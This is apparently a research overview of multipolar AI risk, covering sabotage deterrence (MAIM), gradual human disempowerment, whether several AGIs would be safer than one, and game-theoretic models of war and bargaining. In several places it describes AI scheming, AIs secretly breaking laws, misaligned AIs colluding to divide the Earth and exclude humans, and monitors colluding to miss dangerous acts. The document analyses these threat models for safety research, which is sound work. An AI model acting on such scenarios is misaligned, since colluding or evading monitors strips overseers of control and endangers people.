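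Wildeford and Delaney also compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and object that a victim might be unable to identify an attacker or strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't require retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the rival can use its AI. They are right that anonymous sabotage can still ruin a project. But the victim might still retaliate, which could turn sabotage into war.

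Another obstacle is that governments currently regard training AI as normal business and bombing another country's data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as leaders understand the stakes. They argue that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

Delaney has put numbers on these doubts, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these numbers gives the chance of each outcome:

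| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States doesn't back down | 17% |

Delaney emphasises the 25 per cent chance that MAIM proves correct as a prediction. The 17 per cent is just as important, because a major war is most likely in those cases, although the two countries might instead keep racing under attack or fight only a limited war. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and they leave out what would be MAIM's greatest success, in which the United States never tries for a monopoly because it expects sabotage.

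The attacks most likely to stop a project are also the most likely to start a war. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and security weak enough for rival states to spy on projects and disable them with cyberattacks. But weak security would also make models easier to steal and therefore to spread, which *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends preventing.

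### Attacking before an intelligence explosion

A preventive war is meant to stop a rival before it becomes much stronger, so expecting an intelligence explosion makes such a war more tempting.

An AI project seven months ahead of its rival might automate its research and begin to progress ten times as fast. If the rival waits three months for proof of the speed-up, the gap grows to 34 months of progress at the old speed. After seven months, when the rival can automate its own research, the gap is 70 months. A rival that believes this will want to attack before the speed-up starts or very soon afterwards, when it has the least evidence that one is happening. It may then attack a project that was never going to succeed.

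Rehman and colleagues warn that a state might attack on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this danger is real but blame the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. They think agreed warnings and inspections would make mistakes less likely. Their reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a policy of threatening sabotage also requires states to prepare attacks and convince each other that they will carry them out. This makes a false alarm more dangerous if the inspections never happen.

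Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive war is likely under present conditions. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They cite Burdette and Demelash's RAND paper on preventive attack in support. But they think either state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if its rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Better monitoring could therefore prevent attacks based on false alarms, but it could also provoke an attack if it detected a real intelligence explosion.

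Countries that are far behind in AI may be the most tempted to sabotage their rivals. The United States and China both have AI projects to lose, which gives them some reason not to start a campaign of sabotage. Russia has much less to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in its position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

Taiwan makes the problem worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. China already claims the island, and the United States deliberately leaves open whether it would fight to defend it. A Chinese blockade or invasion could also sabotage American AI companies by cutting off their supply of new chips. The data centres they had already built would keep running, so this would be most useful to China long before an intelligence explosion. If the Chinese government feared an explosion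 in a few years, it would have another reason to act against Taiwan now. Delaney notes that attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun in Taiwan.

### Making AI projects harder to destroy

Some analysts at RAND want states to prepare for a rival's progress instead of threatening to stop it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours restraint, mutual assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war.

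This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining easy to disable. Resilience gives a rival less to gain from a surprise attack, much as submarines did in the Cold War, but it also protects a state that is trying to dominate the others. The choice depends on what superintelligence could do. If nuclear deterrents would survive it, as James Fearon argues, states could tolerate a rival's lead and resilience would be safer. If one state could use it to disarm all the others, they would want to keep the ability to stop that state's project, despite the danger.

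Threats of sabotage could help keep a multipolar world stable for a limited time, while only a few states can build the most powerful AI and they need huge data centres to do it. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to gain some years, until states can move to a system with better verification. The threats would become less reliable as powerful AI needed less hardware or spread to more states. They would be most likely to lead to war if states expected an intelligence explosion soon and had no trusted way to check on their rivals.

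## How humans could lose control without a war between AI powers

Humans could lose control even if several AI powers never attacked or sabotaged each other. Firms and governments may hand more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster than people. Those that refuse may lose customers, investment or influence to those that don't. Humans could lose control this way without anyone wanting it or any single AI rebelling. The economy could keep growing and governments could keep working while human needs had less and less effect on either.

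How fast AI-run firms come to dominate an economy depends on how much delegating to AI helps firms grow. Suppose AI-run firms start with 1 per cent of an economy's output. If they grow by 10 per cent a year and human-run firms grow by 5 per cent, the AI-run firms need about 99 years to reach half of the total. If the rates are 30 and 3 per cent, they need about 20 years. The human-run firms keep growing in both cases, so their shrinking share of the economy doesn't in itself make anyone poorer. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe also has to explain why people would lose what they need to live, or their say over the future.

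### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch offers such an explanation in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He tells several versions of a story about a "production web" of automated companies. The first goes like this:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into software that studies a business and recommends more profitable decisions.
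2. Managers discover that the software can do almost their entire job, including settling disputes between staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.
3. The most automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade with one another and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Eventually they need nothing from companies outside the web.
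4. One company develops a version that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies. The workers get generous retirement packages.
5. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose track of what they are doing. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, nobody can make a legal case that the companies harm consumers.
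6. People realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can stop them.
7. The companies use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, officials find they would have to fight a civil war to do it.

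All the versions end the same way, which is why Critch calls the process robust and "agent-agnostic". He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It also doesn't matter who walks in front. Similarly, shutting down one company or fixing one AI system might not change where the economy is heading. Critch therefore wants researchers to look for ways to reduce competitive pressure as well as make individual systems safe.

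But every version also assumes that the companies don't really serve their owners. Their true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which training has tuned for productive business practices. A company whose AI obeyed its shareholders could be just as automated and trade with the same partners. It might still pollute, because its shareholders would suffer only a little of the damage it does. But shareholders need oxygen, so they would have every reason to support a law against pollution long before it ran out. The story is better evidence that competition could make misaligned AI impossible to remove than that obedient AI would kill everyone.

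### Which AI systems spread

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would also make AI less obedient over time. Natural selection occurs, with or without genes, whenever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems are likely to meet all three conditions, since companies adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever sells.

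The Price equation describes how selection changes the average level of a trait. If copies are faithful, the change in one generation is

Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

where *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is how many copies it leaves and *w̄* is the average number of copies. Cov, the covariance, is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

Suppose that half of all AI agents will secretly break the law when doing so is advantageous, and that in each generation companies make 1.2 copies of these agents for every copy of a law-abiding one. The lawbreakers' share would rise from 50 to about 54.5 per cent after one generation and to about 86 per cent after ten. Hendrycks expects such changes to come quickly, because a new generation of AI might take minutes instead of decades.

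The same equation also allows selection to favour well-behaved AIs. If breaking a law earns a company 100 and the authorities catch it one time in ten, a fine above 1,000 means the lawbreaking agent loses money on average, and companies will copy the honest one. Buyers can also choose obedient systems, much as farmers breed docile cattle. Hendrycks replies that buyers can judge only what they see. An AI that merely appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful, and an AI that is hard to remove from a company's operations will tend to stay. Selection therefore works against humans mainly where they can't detect bad behaviour or don't punish it.

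Hendrycks's evidence from the history of AI supports only part of his argument. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, which made them more versatile but harder to understand. This shows that developers give up transparency for better performance, but not that their systems became more selfish in any dangerous sense. Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that helps an AI spread, often at others' expense, so even a perfectly obedient AI could be selfish by his definition. His examples include an AI that takes someone's job without intending anything.

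### The economy, culture and the state

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of human influence that doesn't depend on selfish AI. Institutions have served people partly because they needed them. If AI can do what people do, that reason weakens in three areas at once:

- **The economy.** AI replaces human workers and then human decision-makers. People lose their wages and also their influence over what companies produce.
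- **Culture.** AI produces a growing share of what people read, watch and discuss. Ideas may then spread because they exploit human weaknesses, even if they do people no good.
- **The state.** A government that gets its revenue from AI instead of its citizens' labour has less reason to represent them. It may become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with no real democratic participation.

Losses in one area make losses in the others harder to reverse. For example, a government that can use AI to shape what people believe can make it harder for them to organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI follow its designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They think it could end in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes resources that the economy could use for something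 else.

One reader of the LessWrong version wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. The reader named rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxes, as one of the few real examples. Many of these states are autocracies. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue for its citizens. This suggests that people who have strong institutions before the money arrives may keep them.

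### Harms that make each other worse

The Oxford philosopher Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers what would happen if AI caused many lesser harms at about the same time. He includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, the spread of biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and growing inequality. Society might survive any one of these, but each could make it less able to cope with the others:

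- Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens governments.
- Emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can buy protection, so those with the most power may have the least reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

A simple model shows why these interactions matter. If each unit of harm leads to *r* further units, and each of those to *r* more, the total is

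1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

The total is twice the original harm when *r* is 0.5 and ten times the original harm when *r* is 0.9, and it grows without limit when *r* is 1 or more. But people can also lower *r*. Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He sets such effects aside to understand how things could go badly wrong, and he claims only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate.

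Bales sees three ways in which the combined harms could become an existential catastrophe. Power could end up with a few people, companies or countries. Humans could hand control to many AI systems, bit by bit. Or a weakened society could fail to stop AI systems from taking over, especially if they already ran most of it. He starts from a world in which no single actor dominates, but the first outcome might leave one that does. Rivalry could then lead to a permanent tyranny in which some humans are still firmly in control.

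### If every AI obeys its owner

Bales gives two reasons why even capable, obedient AI could serve people badly. Each system works for a particular company or country, so the systems may waste resources fighting over how much each side gets. Owners also tend to set goals they can measure, such as economic output, and these goals may differ from what the owners care about.

Competition can keep owners doing something they all dislike. Suppose 100 firms can each gain 10 by handing their decisions to AI. Each time a firm does so, all 100 lose 0.2, perhaps because regulators and courts find the economy a little harder to follow. A firm that delegates is 9.8 better off, whatever the others do. But if all of them delegate, each gains 10 and loses 20.

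A participant in the LessWrong discussion *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that gradual disempowerment is the kind of problem corrigibility would solve. Researchers use the term corrigibility in different senses, but a corrigible AI is roughly one that lets people correct it and doesn't work around them. It could warn an owner that company profits were rising while the owner's life was getting worse. This would be very useful if the owner had made a mistake. In the example with 100 firms, though, an honest adviser would have to tell each owner that delegating is the best choice available, and that everyone would be better off if a law prevented delegation.

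The owners would then have good reason to want that law, and their AIs could help them draft it. This is a strong reply, because a binding law makes each firm 10 better off than if everyone delegates. But it holds only if a government can tell which firms are breaking the law and make them stop, and if foreign competitors face similar rules. In Critch's version with the automated banks, regulation fails because that second condition isn't met. The government also has to act while the country can still manage without the systems being restricted.

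People could also live well without work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how AI could displace workers until they can't afford basic necessities, and notes that meeting those needs would be much of the remedy. A growing economy could make this cheap. Suppose wages make up 60 of an economy's 100 units of output, and AI then raises output to 1,000 while wages fall to zero. A 6 per cent tax on output would replace all the lost wages, and people who own shares might not need the help.

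But the government has to keep collecting and sharing the money once it no longer depends on workers. Courts have to keep enforcing human ownership, and food, land and energy have to remain affordable while AI-run industries bid for them too. Redistribution also replaces people's income but not the influence they had as workers who could strike. People would then depend on voting, property rights or the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI.

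The owners may also have little sympathy for everyone else. If a few hundred owners keep control and the rest of humanity loses it, that is a catastrophe for most people even if the AI obeys its owners. Whether this counts as a permanent tyranny depends on how the owners behave and whether anyone can remove them.

### If misaligned AIs make a deal

In the fastest version of Critch's story, AI systems with their own aims settle their differences peacefully and leave humans out. A company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to build organisations that find business partners, negotiate and trade by themselves. Five of these organisations exist by day 30, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They give people free houses and food, while their anonymous news sites encourage the public to think well of them.

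Early in the second year, three of the organisations begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid conflict, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own. Humans discover too late that none of the three has any interest in keeping them alive.

The agreement makes sense for the AIs. If there are three equally strong AIs and a war would destroy 40 per cent of what they want, each can expect 20 per cent of the original total by fighting and 33 per cent by sharing. They would have a reason to offer humans a share if humans could make trouble for them, but in this story humans have already given up the means to do so. The tools that Clifton hopes could prevent war between AGIs, such as letting rivals inspect copies of each other, would also make such a deal easier to reach.

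None of the replies about obedient AI works here, because a misaligned AI may not warn anyone, can evade laws, and has no reason to pay for human pensions once it is safe from interference. The story also weakens the hope that rival superintelligences would protect humans by keeping one another in check, since rivals can collude.

### Criticism and evidence from 2026

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people are unlikely to put up with a gradual loss of control, though stories about it tend to assume they will. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh. In his view, both include the feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down. People notice what is happening to their societies, form movements, fight over new technology and change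 its direction. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

The prospect of public resistance is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness. In the simple model of interacting harms, resistance lowers *r*, but only if it succeeds. In Critch's version with the automated banks, people ask their governments for help and don't get it. Jedlička also doesn't expect resistance to be peaceful. He thinks the worst disruption may come from social conflict over anticipated AI that nobody has built yet, which he calls a social singularity. His criticism makes gradual disempowerment less certain, but it doesn't make the future much safer.

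Critics also disagree about what counts as losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. A taxi passenger, for example, doesn't steer but still decides where to go. On this view, whether people can still change outcomes they dislike is a better test of control than whether AI runs a company or ministry.

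Nobody has carried out such a test for whole societies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that defines it, even for military AI alone. The paper suggests researchers could eventually detect it by tracking institutions over time, but the decline might be so subtle that they would notice only after people had given up their authority.

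The best evidence so far is about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. It found that assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions involving people's values, which users appeared to follow word for word, and that some users treated the AI as an authority. Conversations with the potential to disempower users also became more common over time in the feedback data, though the study couldn't establish why, and users who send feedback may differ from everyone else. These findings show that people sometimes hand over important decisions voluntarily, but someone who sends a partner a message written by an AI can stop doing so without losing a market to a competitor. The study doesn't show that competition makes companies or governments hand over decisions too, or that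 they couldn't take those decisions back.

### Whether one government could lose control too

Critch thinks a single power could also cover the Earth with factories, but that rivalry makes this more likely because it favours whoever produces fastest. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise classes gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many agents. But those agents don't have to be rival AI powers. They could be thousands of firms competing under one government and using AI from a single supplier. Critch's collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, looks for the explanation more in market structure, including monopolies, regulation and unions, than in what particular firms do.

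A single world government would face no foreign rivals and could make every firm follow the same rules, which would remove the biggest obstacle to stopping the process by law. But delegating to AI would still be cheaper than employing people, and officials might stop checking its decisions after years without a serious mistake. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work would also have less reason to listen to them, and they would have no other country to move to.

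Humans could therefore lose control gradually whether there is one AI power or many. Having several makes the loss harder to stop, because a country that keeps humans in charge may fall behind the others. But if countries can agree on limits and check that others are keeping to them, each can leave important decisions to people without putting itself at a disadvantage.

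## The case that several AI powers are safer than one

Some people think several AI powers would be safer than one, even though they might race or go to war with each other. If a single power turned out to be cruel, mistaken or misaligned, nobody else would be strong enough to stop it.

### The polarity problem

In a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make the case that many autonomous, power-seeking AGIs would be safer than one. Suppose each AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be friendly and can take humanity's side. Even among unfriendly AGIs, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

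The argument depends on how many friendly AGIs humanity needs. With 20 AGIs, the chances are:

| Friendly AGIs out of 20 | Chance of having at least this many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |

Twenty AGIs are a better gamble than one if four friendly AGIs could protect humanity, but a worse gamble if it takes five. The table's figures also depend on each AGI's values being independent of the others'. Developers who use similar training methods may all make the same mistake, in which case 20 AGIs are little better than one.

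Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that long wars between AGIs could kill humanity even if humans took no part in them. If such wars were common enough, it might be safer to accept the one-time risk of a single AGI.

Much the same argument applies to obedient AI, with the owners in place of the AGIs. Everyone depends on one government's decency if it holds all the power. If 20 governments share that power, the decent ones can at least protect their own people, provided the others can't overpower them.

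### Whether several AGIs would survive

A world with several AGIs may be safer and still be unlikely. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first AGI attacks its only rival as soon as it can, and the rival survives if its defences are ready by then. The outcome depends on three lengths of time:

- *A*, the time the leader needs to prepare and carry out its attack
- *D*, the time the follower needs to prepare its defence
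- *L*, the follower's lag behind the leader

The attack succeeds if

*A* < *D* + *L*

Both AGIs also need time before they can attack or defend at all. The model assumes this takes them equally long, so it doesn't affect who wins.

If the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days and a defence about 3, the leader is almost certain to win. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the leader's chance of winning falls to about 0.3 per cent. The attacker has the advantage in this model because the follower has to make up its lag as well as build a defence. With a lag of seven weeks, about as long as the typical leading AI model has stayed on top since GPT-4, the follower would survive only if an attack took over seven weeks longer than a defence.

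Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that the lag and the defence time are both likely to be longer than the attack time. Either condition would be enough for the leader to win, so on their simplest model, the outcome they consider safer may well be less likely.

But an AGI that could probably win may still choose not to attack. If victory is worth *V* to it, a failed attack *F* and peace *N*, an attack with a chance *p* of success is worthwhile when

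*pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*

Suppose an AGI values a successful attack (*V*) at 1, not attacking (*N*) at 0.6 and a failed attack (*F*) at 0.5. It attacks if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If retaliation lowers *F* to 0, it attacks only if that chance is above 60 per cent. Punishing failed attacks can therefore keep several AGIs in existence even when an attack would probably succeed.

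Having more rivals also favours defence. An attacker has to divide its resources among them and defeat every one, while any of them might attack it first. An AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to defend itself, because a stronger rival could destroy it while it prepared an attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making AGIs less certain of their rivals' strength. The usual advice for preventing war is the opposite, because rivals who can see each other's strength settle disputes more easily. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a different conclusion because their models leave out bargaining. If AGIs can make deals and keep them, secrecy about their strength could cause wars.

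They are more cautious about encouraging additional AGI projects. These would shorten the lag between AGIs, but would also make it harder for humanity to agree never to build power-seeking AGI, or to find and disable any that appeared.

### A balance of power among a hundred AGIs

One of Seth Herd's readers suggested a world with a hundred obedient AGIs. Most governments would have one, and perhaps some companies and rich people would too. Everyone else could rent one, with limits on the values they could give it. Any AGI could in theory destroy everything, but the other 99 would oppose it, and they would also stop anyone from creating an AGI that might try. They would know each other's strength so well that the weaker ones would give way without a fight. Ideally, none would hold more than a fifth of all power.

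That limit would stop any single holder from dominating, but three holders at the limit would together have 60 per cent of all power. If they allied, the other 97 couldn't outweigh them. The balance therefore depends on holders changing sides whenever an alliance becomes too strong. Ninety-nine holders would also have far more factories and chips than one, but this protects them only against attacks that greater resources can stop.

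Herd doubts that such a world would last more than a few years. He expects someone to strike first, and he thinks the holders would struggle to avoid preparing for war. Each would want a smarter AGI, partly for its own protection. Even if they all agreed not to build weapons, each would find it prudent to plan some that it could build quickly. An attacker might also make its attack look like someone else's and set two rivals against each other.

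He hoped he was wrong. He wrote that better minds than ours might design agreements to retaliate against any attacker, or that some holders might leave Earth and settle so far apart that they had little reason to fight. But he thought a stable balance would be much easier with fewer holders, so his objection is stronger against a hundred AI powers than against three or four.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist affiliated with Harvard and OpenAI, gives a reason for more optimism in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). If intelligence grows with computing power, well-behaved actors with far more computing power than attackers could anticipate many attacks and find defences the attackers don't know about. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes software flaws cheap to fix and lets even small organisations watch their networks day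 and night. He is less sure about biological weapons. His argument requires the well-behaved actors to keep their lead in computing power, which an even balance among a hundred holders wouldn't guarantee.

### Making a deal instead of fighting

Another reader told Herd that the hundred holders would immediately agree to merge, because war is wasteful and some deal must be better for everyone than fighting. Herd replied that a winner might get more by eliminating its rivals than by sharing with them, and that a holder who cared mainly about the distant future would hardly mind the losses of a short war.

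The merger argument resembles a well-known result in political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two players dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has a 50 per cent chance of winning the $100. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that side A would win, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to sides A and B, as shares of what they are fighting over. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between

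*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*

As long as war costs them something, such a range exists.

This answers part of Herd's objection. Owners who cared only about the distant future might put the cost of war at $1 each instead of $20, but both would still accept any split that gave each of them between $49 and $51. Attacking a rival brings in the whole $100 only if the attack succeeds, and a rational owner has to allow for the chance that it fails.

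The deal may be very unequal, though. If A has a 95 per cent chance of winning and war costs each side $1, A won't accept less than $94. The reader who proposed the merger conceded that one party might dominate it. A deal also protects only those whose consent the others need. In Andrew Critch's story of three AI organisations that divide up the Earth, humans can't resist and get nothing.

Hidden information, one of the causes of war that Clifton adapted from Fearon, can still keep rivals from finding such a deal. In Fearon's example, Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 per cent if it attacked at once. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan couldn't correct Russia's mistake because the Russians wouldn't have believed a boast, and explaining the war plan could have ruined it. In the $100 game, two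 players who are each certain of victory both expect $80 from fighting, and no split of the $100 can give them both that much.

AI powers could fail to reach a deal in the same way if each had a secret model that it expected would win it the war. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AI agents might be able to read each other's code and check in advance whether the other would keep a bargain. Herd doubts that this would work for AGI based on neural networks, because their behaviour is too hard to predict. Inspections might still reveal how much computing power each side has, which would prevent some of the worst misjudgements.

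Leaders may also be unable to promise that they will keep a deal. Suppose A wins with probability *f* if it strikes first and *s* if B does. To be safe, a peaceful split has to give each side at least as much as a surprise attack would, and this is impossible if

*f* − *s* > *a* + *b*

In the same $100 game, fighting costs each side $20. If whoever strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $40 on average, so any split that gives each side at least $40 is safe. If the chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, an attack is worth $60 to each side, and $100 isn't enough to give both that much to stay peaceful.

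Fearon doubts that leaders have gone to war solely because of the advantage of striking first. Even in July 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in that advantage, they didn't think it ruled out a peaceful settlement. They had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle. AI powers with newly invented weapons would not have that experience of peace to reassure them.

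In Fearon's view, fear of a rival's growing strength has mattered more. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ and stay there. A could offer B everything now, but it can't promise to be generous once it is stronger. B does better to attack at once if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − *δ*)²

where *δ* is how much B values next year compared with this year, and *b* is now the cost of war measured in years of having everything in dispute.

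With *δ* at 0.9, *b* at 1 and *p*₁ at 50 per cent, B attacks if it expects A's chance of winning to rise above about 57 per cent next year. But if the chance rose from 50 to 80 per cent in equal steps over five years, B would never attack, because A could compensate it at each step. The speed of AI progress could therefore decide whether bargaining works, since a gradual shift in power allows deals that an intelligence explosion would rule out.

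A rising power can also avoid an attack by giving away some of its strength. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, and a leading AI power might share its chips or models. But a country that gives up a source of power is weaker the next time its rival makes a demand. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

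Fearon is less convinced that wars happen because rivals can't divide what they want, such as a throne. Payments, lotteries or taking turns can usually solve this problem in principle. Powell (2006) argues that when the stakes seem indivisible, the underlying problem is that rivals can't make binding commitments. This seems right for control of a superintelligence. Rivals could draw lots for it, but the loser would have to let the winner take over, and nobody could make the winner keep its promises afterwards.

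AI might help with some of these problems. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, suggests that AI could broker peace treaties or that several parties could share control of a powerful system, though it says both ideas may be long shots. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that people and other agents may not trust AI agents much, because the agents can deceive them and owners can easily create or delete the agents. Binding commitments could make the agents more trustworthy, but could also start a race to make the kind of incompatible commitments that Clifton warns about.

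Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that secrecy and broken promises would be serious problems between AGIs, so they leave bargaining out of their models. A weaker AGI gains nothing from making concessions if the stronger one still benefits from attacking it afterwards. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might give the stronger AGI a reason to keep its word.

### Whether rival AIs would expose one another

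A company or government has good reason to look for faults in a rival's AI, so several AI powers might notice a danger that a single one would overlook. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that many organisations are also more likely to detect deceptive AI, because together they usually do more testing than one. They could also use AI to check other AI, if the systems don't collude.

Barak thinks current models can be trustworthy monitors because of what he calls bounded misalignment. When a model fails at a task, it has usually misunderstood the task or cheated at it, rather than pretending to do it while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. So if one model checks another's work, they have no shared secret goal to collude over.

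Collusion would make extra monitors much less useful. If four monitors each have an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous act, they all miss it about 6 per cent of the time. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that they are all colluding, the figure rises to about 16 per cent, and adding more monitors cannot bring it below 10 per cent.

Barak's view rests partly on how capable models have become without obviously scheming. One OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture, and a summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages, so it could clearly carry out a long plan. He accepts that more capable models might start to scheme and knows that some people think current ones already do so undetected. He wants developers to monitor models throughout training to catch scheming before a model becomes good at hiding it.

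The unauthorised activity that OpenAI reported among its own agents in 2026 makes it unwise to rely on AI monitors without other safeguards, though it provides little evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would cover for one another.

If every AI obeys its owner, whether an AI exposes danger or wrongdoing depends on what its owner wants. A company might reveal a rival's dangerous model to gain customers, or it might keep quiet because a scandal could bring stricter rules for the whole industry. Barak wants oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have powerful AI as well. He points out that an AI monitor could read secret government files and then have its memory erased, and that officials couldn't hide wrongdoing from it in a huge volume of documents.

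### The dangers of a single AI power

Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse, leak or resign. Barak warns that AI systems might do none of these things if a government told them to pursue its political opponents. Legislatures and courts have also adopted AI more slowly than the executive branch, so they may be unable to restrain the executive. He doesn't think giving AI a good character would prevent a seizure of power. An AI working in a secret facility might see too little of the outside world to realise it was taking part in one.

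Herd fears a world with many AGI holders, but he also worries about a world with only one. Sole control of AGI would make a coup much more rewarding, and if a democracy that had it failed even once, the new ruler could use AGI to stay in power indefinitely. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that the struggle for power inside an organisation with sole control would favour ruthless people. No one has yet used AGI to carry out a coup, so these warnings rest on how people have sought power in the past.

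Even a well-meaning sole ruler could make the wrong values permanent. A world government with AGI in 1800, for example, might have preserved slavery forever. Several powers can try different laws and learn from each other's results. And if a single power's AI were misaligned, no other AI would be strong enough to resist it.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* claims that history links unipolar government with totalitarianism and genocide. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because no government has ever ruled the world. Hitler and Stalin took power in a world of many states, so having rivals doesn't stop a state from becoming a tyranny. But rival states did defeat Hitler, and a tyranny that ruled the whole world would have no outside enemy to defeat it.

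Barak worries about policies that reduce competition among AI providers or give only a few people the best AI. In the disaster he describes in most detail, such restrictions lead to war between two powers. Job losses turn Americans against AI, and after an AI-assisted terrorist attack, the government limits new models to laboratories and national security. China starts a secret project. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and cannot resist striking first.

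Barak's story shows why it matters whether the rivals are companies or states. Competition between companies can protect the public if it keeps powerful AI widely available and open to criticism. Two secretive governments could fight a catastrophic war even if neither had a monopoly on AI. Barak offers the story only as an example, and he thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well.

### "Necessarily" and "probably"

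The arguments for several AI powers are strong enough to refute the claim that such a world *necessarily* ends in catastrophe. Defending that claim would require showing that no deal between AI powers could last, however many there were, however gradually power shifted and however little they gained by striking first. Fearon identifies conditions in which deals fail, but those conditions don't always hold. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that they are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. This is less reassuring for rivals who face repeated crises, because each crisis brings a new risk of war.

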